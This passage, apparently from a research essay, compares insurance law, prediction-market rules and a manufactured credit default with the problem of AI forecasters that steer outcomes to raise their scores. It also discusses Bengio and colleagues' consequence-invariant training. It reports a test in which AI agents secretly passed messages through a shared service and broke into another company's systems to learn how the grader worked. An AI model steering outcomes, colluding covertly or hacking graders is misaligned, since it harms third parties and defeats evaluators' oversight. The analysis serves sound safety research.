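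The objective reading is the easiest to apply, because nobody has to find out what the insured was thinking. But it can exclude so much that the policy becomes nearly worthless, because people buy liability insurance largely for accidents they should have foreseen. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, warned in 1921 that restricting insurance to liability without fault would leave policyholders with very little cover.

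The majority reading has an exception for very serious acts. In nearly every state, courts infer that someone who sexually abused a child intended harm, whatever the abuser claims to have believed.

### Control and wrongness

The two minority readings fit different theories of what the rules are for. If the rules exist to limit moral hazard, courts should refuse cover whenever paying would encourage losses, which favours the objective reading. The narrow subjective reading fits the theory that the rules exist to ensure victims are compensated, in which case courts should find cover wherever the wording allows it. Pantin argues that neither theory explains what most courts do.

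According to Pantin, an insurer can almost always refuse to pay if it proves that the insured had substantial control over the act that caused the loss, and that the act was inherently wrong and not merely against the rules. Accidentally breaking a speed limit, for example, is not inherently wrong. If either element is missing, the law generally allows insurance, and whether the insurer must pay depends on the wording of the policy.

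The child-abuse cases are good evidence for this account. An abuser is unlikely to be thinking about insurance, and criminal punishment is a deterrent anyway, so paying would create little moral hazard. The victims also have an especially strong claim to compensation. Under both rival theories, insurers should therefore pay, but courts generally don't require them to.

One proposed compromise would have the insurer pay the victim and then recover the money from the insured. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted this in *Ambassador Insurance v. Montes* (1978), but eight years later it read that decision narrowly. Early drafts of the American Law Institute's restatement of liability insurance law included the idea, but the final version left it out. Pantin attributes the compromise's failure to a widespread feeling that some people do not deserve insurance protection at all.

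Pantin's account describes judges' decisions better than the alternatives, but "inherently wrong" gives little guidance in a new kind of case. What counts as inherently wrong changes with public opinion, as Pantin accepts. American courts once treated suicide as a wrong that cancelled life insurance, but most policies now exclude it only for a limited period. Legislatures can also put victims first, as they have with compulsory car insurance. In 1964 North Carolina's highest court held that an injured person's right to payment under such a policy should not depend on whether the driver acted deliberately.

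### Carelessness, employees and spouses

Until the 1830s, American courts generally treated losses from the insured's own negligence as uninsurable. Willard Phillips, who wrote an 1823 treatise on insurance, thought that insuring against negligence was open to the same objection as insuring against deliberate losses, but to a smaller degree. Judges gradually came to see carelessness as a normal part of living and doing business. In 1941, a federal appeals court observed that negligence contributes to an overwhelming share of fires, that owners buy insurance for this reason, and that insurers set their premiums accordingly.

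In Pantin's terms, people do not fully control their own carelessness, and society does not regard it as inherently wrong. The moral hazard remains, but insurers accept it because they can estimate how often careless people have fires and charge accordingly.

The control element also explains why an employer can have insurance against an employee's deliberate wrongdoing. In *Felsenthal v. Northern Assurance* (1918), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company could still claim for a loss its agent had caused on purpose, unless the agent owned practically all the shares and controlled the company. In lawsuits against employers, by contrast, an employer can be liable for what an employee did at work without having known about it or approved it. Liability insurance would be worth much less to employers if insurers could use the same rule to refuse payment.

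Courts took longer to settle what happens when one spouse burns down a jointly insured home. Until the middle of the twentieth century, they usually treated the couple as one and let neither spouse collect. In *Shearer v. Dunn County Farmers Mutual* (1968), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a husband claim after his wife had burned their house, reasoning that married people remain responsible for their own acts. The same court later allowed an innocent spouse a proportionate share of the insurance money and gave the arsonist nothing.

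Insurers responded by changing their policies to exclude deliberate acts by "any insured" instead of "the insured", and for a time many courts enforced this against innocent spouses. Some courts then overrode the new wording where it gave less protection than a standard policy set by state law, as Louisiana's Supreme Court did for a widow in 1994. Several states have also passed laws protecting victims of domestic abuse. Missouri's law requires the innocent spouse to file a police report and promise to cooperate with any prosecution. States still disagree, but the trend is towards paying the innocent spouse.

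### Who has to prove it

Under an all-risk policy, the insured must normally prove that a loss was fortuitous. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Courts disagree about who must prove whether harm was "expected or intended", because that wording often appears in the policy's definition of coverage. Some require the insured to prove that the harm was neither expected nor intended, while others treat the wording as an exclusion wherever it appears and place the burden on the insurer.

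The burden of proving fortuity is light in practice. Cozen and Bennett, who write from the insurers' side, complain that courts claim to follow the rule but find reasons to make insurers pay. In one of their examples, a house in Michigan slid about 80 feet down a bluff into a lake. The insurer argued that years of erosion had made this inevitable. The jury decided that the house might have survived if not for unusually heavy rain, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

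Cozen and Bennett blame two further developments. Courts had begun to ask whether the insured knew a loss was certain to happen, rather than whether it was certain. The collapse of a processing plant could therefore count as fortuitous even if design errors made it inevitable and any competent engineer would have spotted them. Courts also allowed claims where a cause the policy covered, such as somebody's negligence, had combined with one it did not cover.

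Martinez accepts that the defence rarely succeeds but does not see this as a failure. In the few successful cases, the insured had either acted deliberately or bought cover for a loss that had already occurred. The owner of a badly designed plant has done neither, so refusing to pay would not protect the insurer from manipulation. That is a fair answer if the rule is meant only to deal with insured people who influence the odds. Cozen and Bennett also want it to exclude physically certain losses from insurance.

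### Deductibles and co-payment

Insurers can also limit moral hazard without deciding who was to blame. Pantin mentions deductibles, coinsurance, caps on payment and premiums that rise after claims. The insured pays the first part of a loss under a deductible, and a fixed share under coinsurance, also called co-payment.

Suppose a $60 repair would remove a 5% chance of a $10,000 loss. The repair is worth $500 on average, but an owner with full insurance saves nothing by making it. A $1,000 deductible gives the owner an expected saving of $50, which is less than the repair costs. With a $2,000 deductible or a 20% co-payment, the expected saving is $100 and the repair is worth making. Deductibles and co-payments work without the insurer having to prove negligence, but careful owners also pay part of any loss.

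Cost-sharing is less effective against deliberate losses. If a house worth $200,000 to its owner is insured for $300,000 with a 10% co-payment, the owner can collect $270,000 by burning it down. The insurer also needs a rule against arson, or a policy that pays less than the house is worth. Another option is index insurance, which pays according to something the insured cannot affect, such as regional rainfall.

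### How a forecaster differs from an insured person

Nobody designed these rules for forecasters, so the comparisons that follow are inferences from insurance law and the concert example. The known-loss rule does not transfer well, because an insurer objects when a customer secretly knows more about the event than the insurer does, while a forecaster's job is to know more. A forecaster should lose its score for knowing the outcome only if it knows because it arranged the outcome.

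A more important difference is that courts consider control, intent and wrongness, while training rewards any influence that raises the score. A forecaster that publishes 1 for the concert instead of 0.6 raises its expected Brier score by 0.04. Under the majority reading of "expected or intended", an evaluator could withhold the score only by showing that the forecaster meant to fill the hall or knew that its forecast would probably do so. A system that had learned to influence outcomes without any such aim or knowledge would keep the score and continue learning from it. Under Pantin's account, a forecaster that bought the remaining seats would also keep its score, because the purchase is clearly within its control but isn't inherently wrong.

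The allowance for employees causes the same problem. If an evaluator excused a forecaster for what another program did on its behalf, training would reward the forecaster for having that program buy the seats.

Martinez's question, whether the insured changed the odds, fits training better because it does not depend on blame. Martinez makes an exception for steps the insured takes to prevent a loss, which insurers welcome. That exception could not apply to forecasters, because one that forecasts 0.01 and then gets the concert cancelled has influenced the outcome as much as one that buys the seats.

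Without a test of intent, however, an evaluator faces Cardozo's problem with the objective reading. Almost any useful forecast has some foreseeable effect on its readers, so excluding every such effect would leave few forecasts to score. Some insurance policies withdraw cover if the insured increases the hazard, and many courts enforce these clauses only when the increase is substantial. A scoring rule would need a similar threshold, preferably one based on how much the probability changed.

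The stakes are different too. Most people do not want their house to burn down, even with good insurance, because they would lose their home and pay the deductible. A forecaster whose only reward is its score has nothing to set against what it gains from steering. It is in the position of the stranger who insured someone else's ship. Under the Brier score, the gain from having the event happen, compared with its not happening, is

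−(1 − f)² + f² = 2f − 1

At a forecast of 0.5, the forecaster gets the same score either way, so it has no reason to prefer either outcome. At 0.8 it scores 0.6 higher if the concert sells out than if it doesn't, and at 0.2 it scores 0.6 higher if the concert doesn't sell out. A forecaster with tools therefore resembles a stranger who can choose the size of a ship's insurance policy and which outcome it pays on, and can then influence what happens to the ship.

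This also means that deductibles do not carry over directly. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score leaves the best forecast unchanged. So does a 20% co-payment, under which the forecaster keeps 80% of its score. The expected score for the concert becomes

0.8 × (−0.30 + 0.10f) = −0.24 + 0.08f

and the best forecast is still 1. The reward for steering has shrunk, but so has the penalty for inaccuracy. A co-payment helps only if steering costs the forecaster something besides accuracy. Suppose that the designer charges the forecaster for its spending, and that the remaining seats cost the equivalent of 0.20 points. Buying them improves the full score by about 0.24 and is worthwhile. With the co-payment the improvement is about 0.19, and it no longer is. Influence through the forecast costs nothing to exercise, so this remedy would not reach it.

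Finally, a fire policy pays only if there is a fire, so an insurer can limit its investigations to people who make claims. A forecast earns a score whatever happens, and a forecaster can benefit from either result, so an evaluator would have to examine the concerts that failed to sell out as well as those that did.

Excluding only one outcome would also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose a designer, worried about forecasters buying tickets, stops scoring sell-outs and records a zero for them. A forecaster who believes the probability of a sell-out is 0.6 and cannot influence it now has an expected score of −0.4f², where f is the forecast. The best forecast is 0, even though the forecaster thinks the concert will probably sell out. The exclusion can leave the forecaster better off, because zero is the highest possible Brier score, whereas refusing to pay an insurance claim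 always leaves the claimant worse off. To keep honest forecasting worthwhile, the designer has to drop the question whichever way it turns out.

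## Scoring only events the forecaster cannot influence

An evaluator can fairly exclude a question by deciding to do so before anyone makes a forecast. The evaluator then only has to judge whether the forecaster could affect the event, and doesn't have to prove what the forecaster did or meant. Crop insurers, financial exchanges and AI developers already use similar rules for their own reasons.

### Insurance that pays on rainfall

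Ordinary crop insurance pays for a poor harvest, so a farmer who neglects the field may still collect. Weather-index insurance pays according to a weather measurement instead. For example, it may pay when the season's rainfall at a named weather station falls below a fixed level, whatever happened to the policyholder's own crops. Farmers cannot change the rainfall, and those who irrigate keep all of the extra harvest because it does not reduce their payment.

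The disadvantage is basis risk, the risk that the index does not match the policyholder's actual loss. Rain can fall on the weather station and miss the farm, or insects can destroy a well-watered crop. Suppose in a hundred years the crop fails ten times, the station records ten droughts, and the two coincide seven times. The farmer loses the crop and receives nothing in three years, and has a normal harvest but gets paid in three others.

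Basis risk can be much worse in practice. *Index Insurance Quality and Basis Risk* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2016) studies herding households in northern Kenya that could buy insurance against droughts that kill livestock. The policy paid according to satellite readings of vegetation across a wide area, which a single household could hardly affect. Policyholders still bore an average of 69% of their original risk from severe losses.

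An evaluator could score a forecaster on an index too, though this is an inference from the insurance case. Suppose the band in the concert example also plays in a distant city, where no fans see the forecasts. The evaluator scores the forecaster only on the distant concert and works out the local probability from past experience. If the local concert sells out 80% of the time when the distant one does, and 30% of the time when it doesn't, a forecast of 0.6 for the distant concert implies

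0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

for the local one. The forecaster gains nothing from exciting or discouraging local fans.

The forecaster also gains nothing from learning about the local concert. If a free festival on the same evening has cut the undisturbed probability of a local sell-out to 0.2, the forecaster has no reason to find out, and the evaluator will still publish 0.6. By Chan's formula, with α at one half, publishing 0.6 raises the true probability to 0.4, so the forecast is wrong by 0.2. The index must also be something the forecaster can no more influence than rainfall, and a forecaster with money and access to a ticket site could buy the seats in the distant city.

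### Contracts that exchanges may not list

Prediction markets can rarely replace an event with an index, because traders want to bet on the event itself. Instead, exchanges refuse to list some contracts and exclude some traders. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the exchanges that offer these contracts to the general public. Total trading on them exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

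Federal law lets a registered exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange has to decide this before trading begins, when nobody knows who will trade or what they will do, so it must judge the event rather than anyone's conduct. An evaluator would need to make the same kind of judgement.

The CFTC notes that the legal definition of a commodity covers practically everything except onions and film box-office receipts. Congress banned onion futures in 1958, a few years after two traders bought up most of the onions in Chicago, bet on a fall in the price and then flooded the market. It excluded box-office receipts in 2010, the same year the CFTC approved contracts on them. A studio can influence a film's receipts by deciding how many cinemas show it.

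A March 2026 advisory from CFTC staff drew attention to events that one person or a few people decide. A basketball player can miss a free throw on purpose, but fixing the result of a whole season would require many players to cooperate.

The CFTC's newest rule is narrower than this. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) dates the proposal to 10 June 2026. According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), the agency approved the final version on 4 December, to take effect 60 days after official publication. If a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct, the CFTC can bar it as contrary to the public interest after weighing the risks of manipulation and inside information against benefits such as hedging. A review must begin within 10 days of listing and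 can last up to 90 days.

Under this rule, the risk of manipulation matters only for contracts on the listed activities. The rule treats broad sports results more leniently than single actions during a game, which are easier to manipulate. But a contract on what a chief executive will say appears to involve none of the listed activities, so the older, more general requirement applies instead.

### Traders who can affect the outcome

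Exchanges also ban traders who can affect an outcome. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes informational risk, where a trader uses confidential information, from structural risk, where a trader has actual or potential influence over the event. Trading on confidential information usually breaks the main federal fraud rule for these markets only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. Some exchanges prohibit more than prosecutors could pursue.

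Both risks matter to exchanges, because other traders lose money to an insider who merely knows the answer, but an evaluator has reason to exclude a forecaster only for structural risk.

An exchange must know who its traders are to enforce a ban. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that a separate CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. The new reporting arrangements start on 29 January 2027.

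An evaluator could copy these bans by barring an AI forecaster from questions whose outcomes it can influence and leaving those questions to forecasters that can't influence them. But an AI system's connections are harder to trace than a person's. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which agents that were supposed to work independently found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If an evaluator barred an agent that could buy concert tickets but scored another that could send it messages, the ban might achieve nothing.

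### The Coinbase earnings call

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase held a quarterly call with investors on 30 October 2025. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had staked about $84,000 on which words the company's speakers would use. At the end of the call, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out the remaining words, "Bitcoin", "Ethereum", "blockchain", "staking" and "Web3". Anyone who had bet against those words lost. Armstrong later said he had done it spontaneously, for fun.

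Suppose a forecaster had studied Coinbase's earlier calls and put the chance of "Web3" at 0.1. Its Brier score would have been −0.81. A colleague who planned to hand Armstrong the list could have said 0.99 and scored −0.0001. Going by the scores, the colleague would have seemed to understand the company better.

A ban on traders who can affect the outcome would have prevented Armstrong from betting, but not from speaking, and there was no public evidence that he had placed a bet. The prices on the two exchanges were forecasts, and they influenced the outcome because Armstrong, who could decide it, was reading them. Neither honest traders nor limits on who could trade would have prevented this, so the only remedy was to refuse the contract.

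A question about Coinbase's revenue for the quarter would have been safer. The quarter had ended a month before the call, so insiders might have known the figure but could no longer change it without misreporting it. An evaluator who excludes questions based on influence would accept the revenue question and refuse the one about words said on the call. In September 2026, CFTC staff issued a separate position on contracts about what someone will say.

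### Questions with known answers

Forecasters cannot change events that have already happened, so developers can score a language model on past events if the model does not know how they turned out. The developers choose events that occurred after the model's training data ended, give the model only news from before a chosen date, ask for a probability, and compare it with the known outcome.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a system this way in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. It had an average squared error of 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on the same platforms. Models have improved since then. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* matched or beat OpenAI's much larger o1. Its simulated bets on Polymarket, which could not move prices or give anyone a reason to change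 the outcome, returned more than 10%.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions generated automatically from news articles. It matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025. The researchers drew both the questions and the model's background information from a fixed news archive, because a live search could have revealed later information.

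*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways answers can leak to a forecaster. A search engine told to show only older pages may return one that somebody has since updated. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If an evaluator in 2026 includes only questions with known answers, "Will a person walk on Mars by 2040?" can appear in the set only if the answer is yes. A model that notices this can answer correctly without knowing anything about spaceflight.

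A model with tools might also look for the answers. In the test that Lu and Bengio describe, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated grader worked and make their results look legitimate. Even after an event is over, a forecaster with similar access could look up the outcome or alter the record of it.

Some evaluators prefer open questions because an answer that doesn't exist yet can't leak. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, uses only questions that have no known answer when the forecaster responds. But a forecaster might be able to steer the outcome of an open question, which it can't do with a question about the past. An evaluator concerned about both leaks and steering would have to choose open questions that the forecaster can't influence, such as next month's rainfall, or keep the forecasts hidden and give the forecasters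 no tools.

An earlier forecaster may also have influenced past events. Suppose an older model published a forecast of 1 for half the concerts in a set of records, and nobody published a forecast for the other half. With the usual p and α, 80% of the first group sold out and 60% of the second, or 70% overall. A new model trained on the pooled records would learn to forecast 0.7, which is wrong for both groups. If each record included any published forecast, the model could learn to forecast 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second.

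The new model has no incentive to steer outcomes in this example, since none of its own forecasts affected the records. But its predecessor's forecasts did affect them, and the new model learns from those records. This matters more when a forecast can make itself true. If an older model caused a bank run by forecasting one, the records will make a run look more likely than it would have been without the forecast. The problem will grow as more people consult AI forecasts, unless developers track earlier models' forecasts and who saw them.

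### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues restrict the entire training process, not only the choice of questions. They aim to train a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers.

The predictor starts from a fixed set of records. Each record contains either a direct observation, such as a measurement, or the fact that a named source said something. If a newspaper wrote that a concert would sell out, the record includes only the fact that the newspaper wrote this. The predictor separately assigns a probability to the claim being true. Bengio and colleagues want this separation to stop the predictor from imitating people and picking up their aims.

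The predictor is then trained to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and the records. The training objective is zero if the predictor matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise.

The central requirement is that developers must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. This applies to the objective, the rule for updating the model, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which is a version saved partway through training. Developers therefore must not reward a predictor for making good things happen or for making its own forecasts come true.

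Bengio and colleagues specifically forbid choosing between checkpoints by their error after deployment, and require developers to use measures based on the fixed records instead. The concert shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one checkpoint always says 0.6 and another always says 1, and that the fixed records contain only concerts for which nobody published a forecast. The expected Brier scores are:

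| Checkpoint | On the fixed records | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| States 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| States 1 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

A developer who uses the fixed records will keep the honest checkpoint. If they compare results after deployment instead, they will keep the checkpoint that steers outcomes, and might sincerely believe it was more accurate.

The ban extends to later models, so a developer must not use the results of deployment to select future predictors. This conflicts with ordinary commercial practice, in which companies replace whichever version performs worst with customers. Observations made after deployment can still enter the records for a later training run as evidence about the world, but not as a grade for the predictor that influenced them. These two uses could be hard to separate in practice, because a developer who sees poor live results may redesign the training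 in response without writing a rule that mentions them.

Bengio and colleagues propose training the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers by asking it questions such as "what would happen if this system answered 0.8?" These questions treat the answer as an action taken from outside, and training must not send any correction back through that answer. They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which a prediction changes the outcome, and adding the results to the records so that the predictor can learn how such effects work.

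A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a fixed point, and if there are several, it may choose between them by explicit criteria, such as the least predicted harm. In the bank example, it could publish 0.1 instead of 0.9. The scaffold is then deliberately choosing an outcome, but supervisors can read and audit the criteria it uses.

Lu and Bengio conclude that the design removes the incentive to manipulate people. The longer paper is more cautious, because training that doesn't directly reward steering might still produce a predictor that steers by accident.

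### A symmetry test for steering

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Possible futures can be relabelled so that some trade places while the past and all the starting probabilities stay the same. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats predictors exactly the same after the relabelling. If training favoured a predictor for bringing about one future rather than another that was equally likely at the start, swapping the two futures would reverse the preference, so the training would not be consequence-invariant.

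Their example is a marker that moves along a line, one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, and accuracy gives the predictor no reason to prefer one to another. It could drive the marker to position 10 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right.

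Left and right are equally likely initially, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images. If it pushes the marker right at position 5, it must push left equally hard at position −5. But a predictor aiming for 10 would have to push right at both positions, so it can't be consequence-invariant.

The same condition would let a predictor drive the marker to position 0, because pushing towards the centre from both sides is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed in the predictor's questions, but they do not analyse this. A real event may have few such symmetries. For example, a sold-out hall and a half-empty one are not mirror images, and they are rarely equally likely at the outset.

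The formal requirement is also hard to check from a predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues believe developers could build it into the training objective, and leave its exact relationship to the plain-language requirement for future work. The plain-language requirement is easier to use as a rule for developers because an auditor could inspect training code and records of how checkpoints were chosen.

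### The safety bound and its assumptions

Training might still produce a harmful predictor even without a reward for steering, so Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability that it does. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers. This definition allows for a guardrail that withholds any answer that is too risky by the predictor's own estimate.

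They sort predictors into bands with similar values of the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the predictors are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The share in each band is at most C × R, and the overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

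The argument therefore depends on C and R being small, but Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that C should be small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

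They present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be unrealistic for a neural network, in which a single fault can cause the same error repeatedly. A predictor that has failed to learn that flattery can be harmful might miss the harm in all 100 users' conversations. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones. This search could refute a claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

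The bound also barely applies to ordinary steering. It covers harms that require many errors or very large ones, but a forecaster can push the concert towards a sell-out by publishing one slightly exaggerated number. The requirement itself protects against such cases by removing the reward for exaggerating.

Several further assumptions concern the posterior that the predictor is trained to match. The posterior must be safe to deploy behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers, since many small risks can add up. The starting assumptions and records must not have been chosen to push the world in some direction. Even an accurate predictor will miss a danger that the records do not reveal.

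Bengio and colleagues do not claim to prevent harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse an honest predictor. They leave open whether several predictors remain safe when they interact, and whether an agent built on top of a predictor is safe. They describe what the system for preparing the records must do but give no algorithm for it. The design also calls for training a predictor from scratch, so the argument may not hold if a company applies the design to an existing language model.

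### What exclusion leaves out

People often want forecasts of events that the forecast itself can change. Depositors want to know whether their bank is safe, and health officials want to know how far an epidemic will spread. A strict rule would leave these questions unscored and score only questions about events a forecast cannot affect, such as rainfall.

A forecaster that is never scored on events it can influence can still answer questions about them, but its answers will be untested. Its accuracy on other subjects is weak evidence that those answers are good. For example, a model trained on past bank runs, none of which followed a published AI forecast, may have learned a lot about weak banks but nothing about how depositors react to such a forecast. Consequence-invariant training has less of this problem because the predictor can learn from records of these reactions, but someone has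 to publish forecasts to create those records.

The CFTC's approach suggests a compromise. The agency allows for the usefulness of a contract as well as the risk of manipulation, and the staff's concern is with events that very few people decide. An evaluator could similarly set a limit on Chan's α and score every question below it. For small values of α, the most that a forecaster can gain from steering under the Brier score is

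α²(2p − 1)² / (4(1 − 2α))

The gain depends on the square of α, so it shrinks much faster than the influence. For the concert, with p = 0.6, reducing α from 0.25 to 0.05 reduces the gain from 0.00125 to about 0.00003. The best forecast at α = 0.05 is 0.606, which is close enough to the honest 0.6 for almost any purpose. An evaluator could therefore keep questions that a forecast influences slightly, if someone had measured α.

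The limit would not work for influence through other actions. A forecaster that can buy the remaining seats still gains about 0.24 when α is zero, so the evaluator would also have to know what tools, money and helpers the forecaster has.

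## Cancelling a score after the event

An evaluator who screens questions in advance will miss some kinds of influence. The evaluator may learn only after the event that a forecaster had a budget, a tool or an audience that nobody knew about. The only remaining option is then to void the score, which means cancelling it because of how the event came about. The closest working precedent comes from credit default swaps, where traders changed their contracts after a company agreed to default on purpose.

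### The Hovnanian default

A credit default swap is a contract on whether a company will pay its debts. The buyer makes regular payments to the seller, who pays out if the company defaults. This resembles insurance, but the buyer need not own any of the company's debt or otherwise stand to lose from a default. Swap prices rise when traders think a default is more likely, so other people read them as forecasts.

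The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, writes the standard contracts. Under its 2014 rules, a North American company defaulted if it failed to pay $1 million or more by the end of a grace period. A committee of 15 financial firms decided whether this had happened. The payout was the difference between the face value of the company's debt and the market price of its cheapest bond.

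The Southern District of New York's *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P. et al* (2018), an opinion by Judge Laura Taylor Swain, explains how GSO, an investment firm in the Blackstone group, tried to use these rules. Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, needed to refinance bonds due in 2019. Solus, a hedge fund, had decided in November 2016 that Hovnanian was less likely to default than its bond prices suggested, and by the end of 2017 it had sold $260.5 million of swaps on the company. GSO had bought swaps, and held $333 million of them according to K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018).

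GSO offered Hovnanian loans at below-market rates. In return, a Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of Hovnanian's own bonds, and Hovnanian would promise not to pay the subsidiary the $1.04 million of interest due on 1 May 2018. Hovnanian had the money to pay. The missed payment was just large enough to count as a default under the swaps, but too small to let Hovnanian's other lenders demand early repayment.

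Hovnanian would also issue new bonds that paid only 5% interest and matured in 2040. They were meant partly to be cheap, because a cheaper bond meant a larger payout on the swaps. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* (2018), they traded at about 32% of face value that March. At that price, GSO's $333 million of swaps would have paid roughly $225 million. GSO had counted on profiting from the swaps when it set the loan terms.

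Solus sued on 11 January 2018, alleging market manipulation, and asked the court to stop the deal. Judge Swain refused on 29 January, reasoning that money could compensate Solus for any loss and that ISDA could change its own rules. The deal closed three days later. In April, CFTC staff warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such arrangements "may constitute market manipulation".

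Hovnanian Enterprises' *Form 8-K* (2018) records that on 1 May the company paid every bondholder except its subsidiary. The missed payment started a 30-day grace period. The two sides settled on 30 May. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018) reports that Hovnanian made the overdue payment, Solus dropped its lawsuit, and Hovnanian kept the financing. Because Hovnanian paid within the grace period, there was no default under the swaps, and neither the court nor the committee ruled on whether a deliberate default should count.

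*ISDA's Proposed Rules Aimed At Manufactured Defaults* (2019), by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that opposed the deal, describes a fault that also applies to forecasting. The seller of the credit default swap judged the company correctly but must pay anyway, while the buyer judged it wrongly and collects as if it had been right. A forecaster who gives a 0.99 probability that a concert will sell out and then buys the remaining seats likewise gets credit for a correct judgment without having made one.

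### The credit deterioration requirement

ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019) added a credit deterioration requirement to the definition of a default. A missed payment now counts only if it results from, or results in, a decline in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. The change applies to companies but not governments. It took effect on 27 January 2020, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020). By then, over 1,300 parties had agreed to apply it to their existing contracts.

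Under the words "or results in", a missed payment that begins as an administrative mistake still counts if it then does real damage. The test also requires a causal link. A company in poor financial health may miss a payment for an unrelated reason, so its condition on the day is not enough to decide whether the missed payment counts.

The guidance that accompanies the new definition lists evidence on each side:

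| Evidence that the default was manufactured | Evidence that it was genuine |
|---|---|
| The company arranged it with someone, and an essential purpose was a gain on the swaps | The company had already announced financial distress or sought to restructure its debts |
| The arrangement included new debt that would be the cheapest available, or a large amount of extra debt | The company had hired restructuring or insolvency advisers |
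| Other lenders did not gain the right to early repayment | Other lenders gained that right, or further missed payments or bankruptcy followed |
| The company had enough cash, and there was no technical cause | The company could not refinance |
| The company paid promptly after the grace period | A court or independent insolvency official oversaw the process |
| Only affiliates, or others unlikely to enforce the debt, went unpaid | Several parties held the unpaid debt |
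| | The payment date was the original one, or had changed well beforehand |

No single item is decisive. Five of the six items on the left fit the Hovnanian deal, as expected, since Quinn Emanuel traces many of them to that case and to an earlier one involving the Spanish gaming company Codere. But one item on the right also fits, because 1 May was a regular interest date.

The committee has no duty to investigate, and it may presume that a default is genuine unless it has evidence otherwise. Under the guidance, creditors who hold swaps may also agree to a missed payment as part of a genuine restructuring, and the missed payment will usually still count if the company would otherwise probably have gone bankrupt.

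ISDA accepts that the test may also exclude missed payments that nobody arranged to influence the swaps. A company might withhold a payment for reasons unrelated to its finances. The test is whether the default was a sign of financial weakness, which is what the swaps are supposed to measure, so it excludes manipulation only indirectly.

### A rule or a judgement

The old test was mechanical, and anyone could check whether $1 million had arrived by a given date. Robert Pickel, a former chief executive of ISDA who testified for Solus, told the court that the committee needed this kind of certainty, and that a ban on engineered defaults would force it to inquire into a company's intentions. ISDA responded by asking what caused the default, treating intention as one piece of evidence among others.

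In *ISDA's CDS Consultation* (2019), the law firm Jones Day expected the proposal to reduce manufactured defaults but warned of more discretion, subjectivity and uncertainty. Another law firm, Shearman, called the new determination a significant departure from existing practice. According to *Isda's CDS fix draws murmurs of dissent*, some traders thought the change too weak, and others wanted to know how the test would work.

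The trade publication Risk.net made the best case for relying on judgement in *CDSs get subjective*. Precise rules had made outcomes predictable, and people who knew the rules well had repeatedly exploited them. After the change, a firm that offers cheap loans in the hope of a payout on its swaps might make the loans and receive nothing from the swaps. ISDA (2019) had used the same argument in its first draft. It conceded that the committee can only infer the cause of a default, but added that this uncertainty makes manufactured defaults less attractive. This is true, but the uncertainty also affects honest traders.

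Committee members may also have traded the contracts they vote on. A developer judging whether its own model steered an event would have a similar conflict of interest, since cancelled scores could make its product look worse.

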